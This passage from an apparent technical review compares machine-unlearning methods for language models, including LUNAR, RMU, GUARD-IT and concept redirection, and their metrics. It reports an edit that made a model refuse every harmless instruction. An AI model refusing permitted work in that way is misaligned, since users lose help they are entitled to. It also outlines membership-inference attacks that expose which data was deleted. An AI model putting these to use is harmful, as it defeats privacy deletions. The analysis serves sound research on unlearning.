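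The conflict may be smaller outside such benchmarks. A developer who retrained a commercial chatbot from scratch would also repeat the training that teaches it to admit ignorance, so the retrained model might well answer "I don't know."

### Reasons for each standard

The main argument for the ignorance standard is that false answers can harm users. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model that invents medical information after its developer has removed real patient records. They also argue that an unlearned model should behave as it would if the data were new to it, and that current chat models increasingly respond to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know".

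They add that retraining does not give full control over content, because a model that never saw a document can still answer questions about it once a user pastes it into the prompt. This matters if the aim is to keep a model away from a dangerous subject, but less for a privacy request, since a user who can paste in the document already has the information.

The argument for the retraining standard is that a refusal is weak evidence about what the model still stores. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could know that information about a person is gone if the model always declines to discuss that person. If an unlearned model matched the retrained model in both its replies and the probabilities it gives to different answers, that would be better evidence that the forget set had left no trace.

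### What a refusal can reveal

A refusal can also reveal that somebody asked for a deletion. If a chatbot gives varied, fluent replies about most obscure people but always says "I don't know" about one, a user may infer that the developer removed that person's data. Shen and colleagues raise this objection to DPO, whose refusals are monotonous. They argue that LUNAR's more varied replies lower the risk, but they do not measure it.

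Varying the wording of refusals would not hide a deletion if the refusal itself stands out. On PISTOL, the retrained model guesses about a contract it has never seen, and a model edited with LUNAR may also guess when an attacker makes up the company names. The attacker could then ask about many pairs of names and look for the pair that gets a refusal. This attack would fail if the model admitted ignorance about all unfamiliar contracts, or if LUNAR's edit also caused refusals for the made-up names. Admitting ignorance therefore hides deletions best in a model that already does so for everything else it doesn't know.

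Attackers who can see the model's probabilities do not need its replies to tell which examples it was made to forget. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) tests GUARD-IT, a method that steers activations while the model runs, against five attacks that try to distinguish forget-set examples from examples the model had never seen. Before unlearning, the attacks had an area under the curve (AUC) of about 1.00, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. GUARD-IT lowered it to about 0.25 for four of the attacks and 0.71 for the fifth. The AUC falls below 0.5 when the forgotten answers become less probable than answers the model never learned. An AUC of 0.25 is no safer than 0.5, because an attacker who reverses the decision rule gets 0.75.

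*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of LUNAR on news articles from MUSE, another unlearning benchmark. A leakage score of 0 means that an attacker can recognise the articles as training data no more easily than on the retrained model. The score was −98.7 before unlearning and −99.8 after LUNAR, so the edit gave no protection against this attack. Zhai and colleagues ran LUNAR as a competitor to their own method, which scored −5.2. LUNAR's developers might have chosen better settings.

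### The Deviation Score

Shen and colleagues measure success by the distance from a ROUGE-1 score of 0 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set. With $F$ for the forget-set score and $R$ for the retain-set score, the Deviation Score is

$$\mathrm{DS} = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}.$$

On PISTOL with Llama 2 7B, LUNAR has $F = 0.007$ and $R = 0.922$, which gives

$$100\sqrt{0.007^2 + 0.078^2} = 100\sqrt{0.000049 + 0.006084} \approx 7.8.$$

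Almost all of this error comes from the retain set. The retrained model, by contrast, answers the retained questions perfectly but scores 0.341 on the forget set, so its Deviation Score is 34.1.

The retrained model has never seen the forgotten contract, so its score of 0.341 must come from lucky guesses and from wrong guesses that share words with the right answers, such as "The State of California" for "The State of New York". A lucky guess is easy on the two questions whose answer is "Customer", because the obvious alternative is the seller. The same thing happens on TOFU, where Maini and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 0.364 for Llama 2 7B before it had trained on the fictitious authors. If a model instead says that it cannot determine a date, its answer shares no words with "06-02-1998" and scores 0.

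The Deviation Score thus favours the ignorance standard. A model that refused every forgotten question but scored only 0.659 on the retain set would also get 34.1, so the score penalises guessing like the retrained model as much as losing a third of the score on retained knowledge.

To see how much depends on this choice, one can measure the distance from the retrained model's own scores instead, $100\sqrt{(F-0.341)^2 + (1-R)^2}$:

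| Llama 2 7B on PISTOL | Forget ROUGE-1 | Retain ROUGE-1 | Deviation Score | Distance from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.341 | 1.000 | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
| DPO | 0.200 | 0.890 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO | 0.380 | 0.882 | 39.8 | 12.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.507 | 0.866 | 52.4 | 21.3 |

LUNAR falls from first place to last, because the other three methods that Shen and colleagues tested have distances between 22 and 26 from the retrained model. NPO comes closest.

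But the new ranking does not show that NPO has forgotten more. A forget-set score of 0.38 could come from a model that guesses wrongly throughout, or from one that remembers some answers exactly and misses the rest. Two answers with the same low ROUGE score can also be very different, which is why Maini and colleagues reject ROUGE as a test of similarity and use probabilities in their own test.

### Forget quality

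The test starts from a truth ratio for each forget-set question $q$. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a$ in the same format. If an author writes historical fiction, for example, a wrong answer may say romance. The truth ratio compares how probable the model finds them:

$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

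The exponents correct for length, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The formula uses a paraphrase because the exact wording from training may have an inflated probability. A model that retains the answer gives the paraphrase a higher probability than the wrong answers, so its ratio is low. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, the distribution of ratios peaked just below 0.6 before unlearning, while the retrained model's was centred on about 0.9.

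Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. The unlearned model passes if the p-value is above 0.05, because the test cannot then reliably distinguish it from the retrained model.

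A model that refuses can fail because the truth ratio doesn't measure how probable a refusal is. Suppose the paraphrase has a length-corrected probability of 0.5 and the wrong answers average 0.3. Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of 0.6. If unlearning makes refusal so likely that these probabilities fall to 0.005 and 0.003, the ratio is still 0.6. The model no longer gives the answer, but the true answer is as probable relative to the wrong ones as it was before.

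Training on "I don't know" seems to have roughly this effect. Zhai and colleagues reproduce earlier results in which a Llama 2 7B model trained this way to forget ten TOFU authors had a ROUGE-L of 0.02 on the forget set. But it gave the true answers an average length-corrected probability of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for the retrained model, and its forget quality was below 0.01.

Redirection did better in the same comparison. LUNAR had a forget quality of 0.87 for ten authors and 0.47 for twenty. Nullify, which steers activations away from those for the known answer and towards those for "I don't know", had 0.96 and 0.58. All four values pass, so steering activations towards a refusal-like state does not by itself make a model fail the test. However, LUNAR's ROUGE-L for ten authors was 0.30, whereas Shen and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 0.109 for forgetting one author. The LUNAR model in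 this comparison may have refused less consistently than theirs. If so, its high forget quality may be partly due to wrong guesses.

The test is also easier to pass with fewer questions. It compares 40 ratios when the model must forget two authors and 200 when it must forget ten, so the larger set can reveal smaller differences. The test also doesn't check whether the model still writes sensible text. Turani and colleagues found a method that passed on the two-author task with a score of 0.58, even though an automatic classifier rated much of its output as gibberish.

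### A control that tells the model to refuse

Turani and colleagues tried to separate refusing from forgetting with a control experiment on Llama 3.2 1B. GUARD-IT has a gate that compares each question with the forget set and steers the model only if the question is similar enough. The control kept the same gate but replaced the steering with a prompt instruction to refuse and not to guess or restate any related information.

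The reported memorisation score, despite its name, is higher when the model has forgotten more. It combines four measures: how much of the answer one can extract, how much the model reproduces exactly, the probability of the paraphrased answer, and a version of the truth ratio. The score is the harmonic mean of one minus each measure, so a high value on any one measure keeps the score low.

| Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU | Two authors | Ten authors |
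|---|---|---|
| **Memorisation score** | | |
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Refusal instruction | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Retrained model | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| **Forget quality** | | |
| Refusal instruction | 0.003 | $5.9 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| GUARD-IT | 0.77 | 0.0014 |
| **ROUGE-L on the forget set** | | |
| Refusal instruction | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Turani and colleagues conclude that a guardrail differs from unlearning because an instruction can withhold an answer but leaves the answer's probability largely unchanged. GUARD-IT's memorisation score is close to the retrained model's, but it fails the forget-quality test for ten authors.

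The ROUGE-L scores suggest a simpler explanation for the control's poor result: this small model mostly did not refuse. The instruction suggests refusing with an apology for being unable to help, which would share few words with a biography. The gate fired on 86% of the questions about the ten authors. If the model had refused all of these with a score of 0 and answered the other 14% almost perfectly, the average would have been about 0.13, but it was 0.72.

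The control is therefore weak evidence about models that do refuse. It also tests a prompt instruction rather than redirection towards refusal. LUNAR changes a layer's output directly, and the forget-quality results from Zhai and colleagues suggest that this can alter the model's preference between true and false answers.

### Ranks and extraction in LUNAR's own results

Besides evaluating the replies, Shen and colleagues measure how highly the model ranks the tokens of the true answer among possible next tokens. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the rank over all tokens of the answer. The top-100 hit ratio is the share of those tokens that rank among the model's 100 most likely next tokens. If an answer has four tokens with ranks 1, 2, 4 and 200, its MRR is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.005)/4 \approx 0.44$ and its hit ratio is 0.75.

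MRR and hit ratio can show whether a model that refuses to answer still ranks the true answer highly, which ROUGE cannot. After DPO on PISTOL, Gemma 7B still ranked the true tokens at or near the top, with an MRR of 0.894 and a hit ratio of 1.000, even though its forget-set ROUGE-1 of only 0.093 suggested good forgetting. With LUNAR, the same model had an MRR of 0.082.

The forget-set values for LUNAR are below those of the retrained model in every case that Shen and colleagues report:

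| | MRR, retrained | MRR, LUNAR | Top-100, retrained | Top-100, LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PISTOL** | | | | |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.172 | 0.073 | 0.686 | 0.370 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.845 | 0.601 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.556 | 0.168 | 0.810 | 0.462 |
| **TOFU** | | | | |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.160 | 0.124 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.250 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.107 | 0.024 | 0.220 | 0.181 |

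The retrained model has high values on PISTOL because many tokens are easy to guess in short answers made of dates, numbers and stock phrases. LUNAR's hit ratio of 0.601 on Gemma therefore does not mean that the model remembers 60% of the contract. The Llama 2 values on PISTOL also look unreliable. The retrained Llama 2 model answered every retained question correctly, which should put the true tokens at rank 1, yet its MRR on those questions was 0.217, compared with 1.000 for Gemma and Qwen2.

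LUNAR's low values are good under the ignorance standard, since they suggest that the true answer is not ranked just below the refusal. But they are too low under the retraining standard, because the true answers rank lower than they would in a model that never saw them. This difference could help an attacker identify the forget set, as in the attacks on GUARD-IT.

Shen and colleagues report an "ES score" for Llama 2 7B without defining it. Turani and colleagues use "ES" for extraction strength, which usually means the share of an answer that a model can complete correctly when given the beginning. If Shen and colleagues mean the same thing, their score can detect knowledge that the model reveals when given the first few words of an answer, even if it refuses the plain question.

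On the PISTOL forget set, LUNAR scores 0.25, while the other methods score between 0.52 and 0.77. The paper gives no score for the retrained model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.25 is guesswork. On the TOFU forget set, LUNAR scores 0.04 and three methods based on gradient ascent score 0.02, so the paper is wrong to claim that LUNAR scores lowest. Those three methods score only 0.23 to 0.35 on the retain set, where LUNAR scores 0.95, so their lower forget-set scores probably reflect general damage to the model.

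## The destination: refusal, ignorance, another concept or noise

A chat model may decline a question for two reasons. It may refuse to give information it has, such as how to commit fraud, or it may have no answer to give, as when a user asks for the capital of a country that does not exist. Both replies can start with the same apology, and unlearning can redirect the model's activations on forgotten data towards either state.

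Ignorance and refusal should produce different behavior when the user pastes the missing document into the prompt. A model that only lacked the information can then answer, as a retrained model does, while a model that treats the subject as off limits should still decline. Shen and colleagues suggest that LUNAR works better than retraining in this situation because the edit disrupts the model's processing around the forget set, but they report no test of this. If they are right, the edited model is refusing, even though its replies claim ignorance.

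Joad and colleagues' comparison of refusal directions suggests that the two states are distinct inside the model but have similar effects. Redirecting activations towards either state can therefore probably make a model decline to answer, though the choice may affect the reason it gives.

### LUNAR's two reference sets

LUNAR's first reference set is a collection of harmful prompts from Arditi and colleagues, which covers harassment, disinformation, fraud and other illegal acts. For the second, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Describe the rules of the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq." They recommend these invented questions especially for models without safety training. Neither set needs to be related to the knowledge to be forgotten.

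They compared the two sets on facts that models had learned in their original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. They removed individual facts of this kind from five models:

| Model | Retain ROUGE-1, harmful prompts | Retain ROUGE-1, invented questions | Control score, harmful prompts | Control score, invented questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.694 | 0.654 |
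| Llama 3 8B | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.673 | 0.620 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.671 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.683 | 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.653 | 0.675 |

The forget-set ROUGE-1 was 0.000 in all ten cases, and the choice of reference set changed the retain score by at most 0.009. Gemma 7B lost more retained knowledge than the other models, but it lost the same amount with both sets, so the destination is probably not the cause.

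A forget score of zero is easier to reach here than on TOFU because most of the answers are short names, which a refusal does not repeat. The score shows that the model no longer says who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Shen and colleagues do not report whether it could still answer the reverse question by naming a play by Shakespeare.

The harmful prompts produced higher control scores than the invented questions on three of the five models and on average (0.675 against 0.658), even though the aim is for the model to admit ignorance. The control score may not distinguish admissions of ignorance from refusals, because its list of desired statements contains both. "I don't have the specifics you're looking for" admits ignorance, while "this information cannot be provided" would also suit a refusal.

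LUNAR's replies can also combine refusal and ignorance. When asked what kind of books the fictitious TOFU author Jaime Vasquez writes, the edited Llama 2 7B apologised and replied that it could not provide the information because it had no access to "his personal information or literary works". Having no access implies ignorance, but the mention of personal information sounds like a refusal on privacy grounds.

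### Why harmful prompts may work better after fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues state that harmful prompts work better than invented questions when the knowledge to be forgotten was learned in fine-tuning, but they give no figures. They note that models are often worse at admitting ignorance after fine-tuning, and cite *Don't Make It Up* (2025), a paper by four of the same researchers on how to preserve this ability.

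Fine-tuning on PISTOL seems likely to damage the ability, because all its questions have a definite answer and its company names look much like "ftszeqohwq". Before fine-tuning, such a name is a good sign that the model cannot know the answer. Afterwards, the correct answer to a question containing such a name is often a date or an address. This would fit the retrained model's tendency to guess.

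If the fine-tuned model also makes up rules for the imaginary sport, the average activation on the invented questions represents guessing instead of admitted ignorance, and the unlearning vector moves activations on the forget set towards more guessing. A short round of fine-tuning on contracts is less likely to change how the model responds to harmful prompts, because they look nothing like questions about contracts.

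A developer could guard against this problem by running the reference prompts through the fine-tuned model and keeping only those it still declines. Shen and colleagues do not describe such a filter.

Harmful prompts also have a drawback, since they may lead the model to treat an ordinary question as dangerous, as in the yoga example. LUNAR's choice of layer reduces this risk. The risk matters more for some subjects than others, because a reply that cites danger would be absurd for a question about a sales contract but appropriate for a request for instructions on growing a pathogen.

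### Noise as a destination

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) uses a destination that has no meaning. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. RMU draws one random vector at the start and trains the model so that its activations on the forget set move to that vector. Write $a$ for an activation in the model during training and $a_0$ for the same activation in the original model. In the notation used here, the loss that Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give for RMU is

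$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\lVert a - c\,u\rVert_2^2 \; + \; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\lVert a - a_0\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $u$ is the random direction, a vector of length 1, and the scaling coefficient $c$ sets how far out the destination lies. The retain weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training protects the retain set.

LUNAR's shift preserves the differences between questions, whereas RMU pulls every forget-set activation to the single point $c\,u$. If training succeeded perfectly, the activation at that layer would be identical for every forget-set token, so it would carry no information about what the user asked.

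RMU draws each coordinate of the direction $u$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and then rescales the vector to length 1, so no coordinate is negative and different draws of $u$ point in similar directions. Before rescaling, the product of two independent coordinates averages 1/4 and the square of one coordinate averages 1/3, so two such vectors with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Vectors drawn uniformly from all directions would have a similarity near 0.

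A random direction is still unlikely to match a meaningful one. Dang and colleagues prove that if $u$ is drawn evenly from all directions in $d$ dimensions, its cosine similarity to a given concept vector lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right).$$

With 4,096 dimensions, which is typical of a 7B model, and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the probability is at least 98.8%. The proof does not cover vectors without negative coordinates, but the researchers measured the similarity of random vectors to directions for truth, sentiment and refusal, which was close to zero. RMU is therefore unlikely to move activations into a refusal-like region by accident.

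The scaling coefficient may matter more than the direction. According to Dang and colleagues, Li and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the activations' greater length rather than their direction. A long enough random vector adds so much noise to the residual stream that later layers can no longer extract the knowledge from it. The length needed depends on the layer. In a related method of their own, Dang and colleagues used a coefficient of 14 at layer 7, 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30. Adaptive RMU, an earlier proposal from members of the same group, replaces the fixed coefficient with one proportional to the length of each original forget-set activation.

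Even a random destination has to stay fixed throughout training. Dang and colleagues tested this by adding a random vector to the forget-set activations of Zephyr 7B, a chat model. They measured forgetting with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. With one fixed vector, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they drew a new vector at every training step, accuracy stayed at 53.1%, and the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the originals.

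The squared loss explains the difference. If the target is $a_0 + c\,u$ and $u$ keeps changing, the activation that minimises the expected loss is the average target, $a_0 + c\,\mathbb{E}[u]$. If $u$ is equally likely to point in any direction, its average is zero, so the minimiser is the original activation, $a_0$.

### RMU on single facts

On PISTOL, RMU made Llama 2 7B produce gibberish. When asked for the effective date of the forgotten contract, the model replied with a number followed by the word "name" and strings of quotation marks, over and over.

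To check whether better settings would help, Shen and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the scaling coefficient and the retain weight on Llama 2 7B. They do not name the dataset, but one combination has exactly the scores that they report for PISTOL elsewhere. These five show the range, with Deviation Scores computed from the two ROUGE-1 scores:

| Coefficient $c$ | Retain weight $\beta$ | Forget ROUGE-1 | Retain ROUGE-1 | Deviation Score |
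|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,600 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 800 | 1,600 | 0.575 | 0.885 | 58.6 |
| 800 | 1,200 | 0.322 | 0.759 | 40.2 |
| 800 | 600 | 0.080 | 0.508 | 49.8 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 76.5 |

Stronger noise generally lowered both scores, and a higher retain weight generally raised both. No combination removed the contract while keeping the others intact.

The main comparison in the LUNAR paper gives RMU a Deviation Score of 58.6, the best of any combination with a retain score above 0.8, which is roughly the minimum for the competing methods. With a slightly lower minimum, RMU would have scored 40.2, about level with NPO but still far behind LUNAR. The search tried no coefficient below 300. Coefficients do not carry over between models, because activations differ in size, but smaller values might have been worth trying, since the combination of 300 and 300 scored 40.8,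 almost as good as the best.

Shen and colleagues report that forgetting levels off as the noise gets stronger, with forget scores mostly staying at 0.13 or above. They conclude that some facts remain because RMU cannot separate them from retained ones. The remaining scores could also be due to chance, since the retrained model scored above 0.13 by guessing. The contract has 20 questions, so each fully correct answer adds 0.05, and a score of 0.13 is worth fewer than three correct answers.

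They offer two explanations for RMU's poor results. First, random destinations work best in early layers, where RMU applies them by default, but noise there disrupts the abstract features that the model needs to tell one contract from another. Second, RMU relies on retained text that differs clearly from the forgotten text, such as Wikipedia articles when the forget set is about hazardous biology, but the retained contracts in PISTOL have the same form as the forgotten one.

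The loss shows why such similarity causes damage. The opening words of a PISTOL question, before the first company name, produce the same activation $a_0$ in both sets. If these words are equally common in the two, training has to find one activation $z$ that minimises $\lVert z - c\,u\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert z - a_0\rVert^2$. The solution is

$$z = a_0 + \frac{c\,u - a_0}{1+\beta}.$$

Training therefore moves the activations of these words part of the way towards the noise in retained questions too. For large $c$, the distance grows with $c$, and it shrinks as $\beta$ increases, which is consistent with the trend in the search. The same conflict over shared words arises in LUNAR. But its vector is only as long as the distance between two averages that occur naturally in the model, so moving activations by a fraction of it is less likely to take them outside the range that later layers can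 process.

RMU works much better at removing broad topics, the task for which Li and colleagues designed it. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, it lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP to 26.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.4% to 55.3%. The results on PISTOL are therefore evidence only against using noise to remove single facts.

### A chosen concept as the destination

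If forgetting needs only a long and consistent push, the push might as well point somewhere useful. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with the direction of a concept, $\lambda$, and trained forget-set activations towards

$$a' = a_0 + c\,\lambda.$$

This has the same form as LUNAR's target, with $c\,\lambda$ in place of the unlearning vector. The direction $\lambda$ is the weight vector of a simple classifier trained to separate two kinds of activation, such as those on true and false answers. The forget set consisted of biology papers and cybersecurity code, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. Training changed the down-projections of three early layers.

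They predicted that the model would forget the hazardous material and also show more of the chosen concept. For truth, they tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods:

| Model and destination | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 55.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Zephyr 7B, random | 55.9 | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Zephyr 7B, truth | 62.3 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
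| Mistral 7B, original | 42.6 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Mistral 7B, random | 42.9 | 25.5 | 53.6 |
| Mistral 7B, truth | 49.9 | 25.0 | 53.0 |

Truth and noise produced nearly the same amount of forgetting, but only truth clearly raised the TruthfulQA scores, by 7.3 points on both models.

The method of redirection also mattered. When Dang and colleagues used the truth vector as RMU's fixed destination, the gain on the same test was only 1.1 points for Zephyr and 3.7 for Mistral. This may be because adding a vector preserves the activation's original content, which later layers need in order to answer.

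The gain in truthfulness means that the edit is not selective. TruthfulQA contains no questions from the forget set, so a perfectly selective shift would have left the model's answers unchanged. The Wikipedia text in the retain set evidently does not protect the model's answers to every other kind of prompt.

Redirecting activations towards refusal can make a model refuse requests unrelated to the forgotten data. Dang and colleagues computed a refusal vector from harmful and harmless instructions and trained the forget-set activations towards it. Llama 3 8B then refused 100% of ordinary, harmless instructions, up from 3.8%. With a random vector, it refused 4.8%. Yet the refusal-trained model's MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, probably because MMLU is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model never has to write a reply. Redirection towards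 refusal therefore needs to be tested with written answers to everyday requests.

They found side effects for other concepts too. A sentiment vector made Zephyr label 44.9% of negative sentences as positive, compared with 13.3% before and 16.8% with a random vector. A vector for Vietnamese made Vietnamese appear in 62% of Zephyr's continuations of English text, up from none. A vector derived from prompts that ask for a country's capital made Mistral give the capital in 70.4% of cases, up from 11.9%, when the prompt contained only the country's name and the word "Label".

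Not all of these effects were as specific as Dang and colleagues suggest. With the vector for capitals, Zephyr's accuracy on antonyms dropped from 6.1% to zero, although they write that this vector left unrelated tasks unaffected. In a test for bias, a vector against stereotypes lowered Mistral's share of stereotypical answers by 24.2 percentage points. A random vector lowered it by 14.0 points, so more than half of the effect may be unrelated to the concept.

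Random vectors can themselves damage the model's output. In one sentiment test, Mistral with a random destination gave neither of the two permitted labels for 93.2% of positive sentences, although the original model always gave one. In another run with a random destination, it gave neither label for only 0.5% of negative sentences. A developer who chooses noise has little control over this damage.

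Strong side effects can also come with a loss of general knowledge and incomplete forgetting. A vector from prompts with worked examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics problems from 10.1% to 47.2% on prompts without examples. But its MMLU score fell from 71.8% to 58.7%, and its WMDP score fell only to 41.6%, well above chance. For this model, the researchers set the retain weight to 1 instead of the usual 1,200, which may explain some of the loss.

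Forgetting was less complete on the Harry Potter books from MUSE. Both destinations reduced the score for word-for-word reproduction from 99.7 to about 11, but they had much less effect on knowledge of the books. The knowledge score fell from 46.4 to 41.9 with the truth vector and rose to 48.5 with a random one.

Dang and colleagues had a larger model judge which of two replies was more grammatical. Concept destinations often produced better text than a random one on hazardous questions, but worse text on MMLU questions. The researchers suggest that the MMLU text was worse because concept vectors overlap with features the model needs for retained subjects.

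Adding the truth vector while the model ran, without any training, raised TruthfulQA scores, and a stronger vector raised them more. But the model did not selectively forget, because WMDP scores either stayed the same or fell together with MMLU scores. This is expected, since the vector affected every prompt equally. The experiment had no gate to control when steering was applied, so it is not evidence against methods such as GUARD-IT, which have one.

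Gu and colleagues (2026) combine refusal with RMU in a method called ReVa. According to Dang and colleagues, ReVa replaces RMU's random vector with a refusal vector in order to make the unlearned model more honest.

### Replacing one subject with another

Rank-one concept redirection (ROCR) redirects a forgotten subject to a different subject that the model has learned about. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* proposes it as a remedy for forgetting that depends on how a question is phrased. The researchers trained a Llama 3 model to reply "I don't know" to questions about 200 famous people, and it learned to decline one form of question but retained the facts. The average probability of the correct answer fell by 58% for plain questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and only about 5% for multiple choice.

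Gradient ascent did better on fill-in-the-blank questions, with a reduction of 49%, but the reduction on multiple choice was only 20%. According to the researchers, this is because gradient ascent suppresses particular words. It can make "1947" improbable as Stephen King's year of birth, but it does not train the model to avoid the letter "A" when option A is 1947.

The subject stays the same across all these forms, so ROCR edits how the model represents the subject. In an example from *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, it redirects "Stephen King" to "Donald Trump", and the model then handles questions about King in any format as if they were about Trump. ROCR calculates the edit directly, without training, in seconds. The paper reports that ROCR makes the model forget more thoroughly than standard methods do, preserves unrelated knowledge better and keeps replies natural.

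However, a natural reply from such a model is usually false, because it presents facts about Trump as facts about King. This could be especially bad for a private person who has asked for deletion, since the model would replace true statements about them with somebody else's biography. The result also doesn't meet the retraining standard, because a retrained model would have no reason to keep giving Trump's details.

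The replacement also has to differ from the original on the facts that the model should forget. Trump was born in 1946 and King in 1947. The paper's sample multiple-choice question about King's birth year has 1947 and 2004 among its options, and a model redirected from King to Trump could well pick 1947.

### Models with no refusal-like region

LUNAR can only aim at a state that the model already has. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on models trained to admit ignorance or at least to decline, and that raw models may lack this ability. A raw model has only learned to continue text, so if a user asks about an imaginary sport, it may invent some rules. Subtracting the averages would still give a vector, but it would represent differences in topic and wording and wouldn't lead to a state of "I cannot answer".

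Noise and other concepts can still serve as destinations for such models. Dang and colleagues used a version of Mistral 7B without instruction training, and both the random and the truth destination lowered its WMDP accuracy to about 25%. For the refusal experiments, they switched to the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B.

A model that can refuse may still respond weakly to a refusal vector. Before unlearning, Zephyr 7B refused 90.3% of harmful requests and Llama 3 8B refused 98.1%. But when Dang and colleagues trained both models towards refusal, Zephyr refused only 37.5% of harmless instructions, while Llama 3 refused all of them. The smaller coefficient for Zephyr, 18 instead of 24, may account for part of the gap. A developer who wants to use refusal as the destination therefore has to check that the vector produces refusals in their particular model.

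## Are contrastive pairs needed?

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from two groups of prompts that differ in one property. LUNAR instead subtracts the average activation on, say, contract questions from the average on harmful requests, although the two groups have little in common. Shen and colleagues conclude from LUNAR's success that steering does not require contrastive features. Their results support using groups that differ in topic and wording, but the groups still contrast in one important way, because the model answers the contract questions and declines the harmful requests.

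### Pairs, matched groups and unrelated groups

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* uses contrastive pairs in which both prompts contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, only one of which corresponds to the behaviour of interest. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's therefore cancels out the topic of the question.

Matched groups are looser than contrastive pairs. Individual prompts have no counterparts, but the groups are similar on average except for one property. The harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used come close to this, since both are requests to a chatbot. Unrelated groups, such as LUNAR's contract questions and harmful requests, differ in many ways.

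The calculation is the same in each case. With $n$ matched pairs, the average difference within pairs equals the difference between the two group averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\big) = \bar a^+ - \bar a^-.$$

Shuffling the pairs would therefore leave the vector unchanged. Matching affects the vector only through the choice of prompts, which keeps unintended differences out.

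Matching also reduces noise. Suppose that one coordinate of the activations has variance $\sigma^2$ in each group and that its values within a pair have correlation $\rho$. The same coordinate of the steering vector then has variance

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

For unrelated prompts, $\rho = 0$. With $\rho = 0.9$, ten pairs give as precise an estimate as a hundred unrelated prompts per group. This advantage matters less for LUNAR because the vector has to fit the average of exactly the questions in the forget set, so only the reference set is a sample from a larger group.

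### The argument for unrelated groups

Shen and colleagues conjecture that transformers, particularly in their middle layers, combine the information in a prompt into abstract features. If so, the prompts in a group can share a hidden feature even if nobody could name its opposite. Subtracting the first group's average activation from the second's would then give a vector from the first feature to the second, and adding this vector should make the model behave as it does on the second group.

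The evidence that a forget set has such a feature is indirect. Redirection worked best in the middle layers, as expected from the argument. In plots by Shen and colleagues, forget-set and retain-set activations also form clearly separate clusters, but these plots show models after unlearning, when LUNAR has already trained them to separate the two sets.

By contrast, Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, found that activations on the forget and retain sets overlapped heavily in plots of models before unlearning. Their models process images as well as text, and their unlearning method is derived from LUNAR. The only feature that the prompts in a forget set share may therefore be that they are questions of a certain kind, such as questions about people or contracts.

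If forgotten and retained contracts have nearly the same average activation, the unlearning vector still leads from contract questions to refusals. But it would be nearly the same vector for any contract in the collection, so it would contain almost no information about which one to forget. The trained detector in LUNAR's down-projection would have to supply that information.

### What matching the averages achieves

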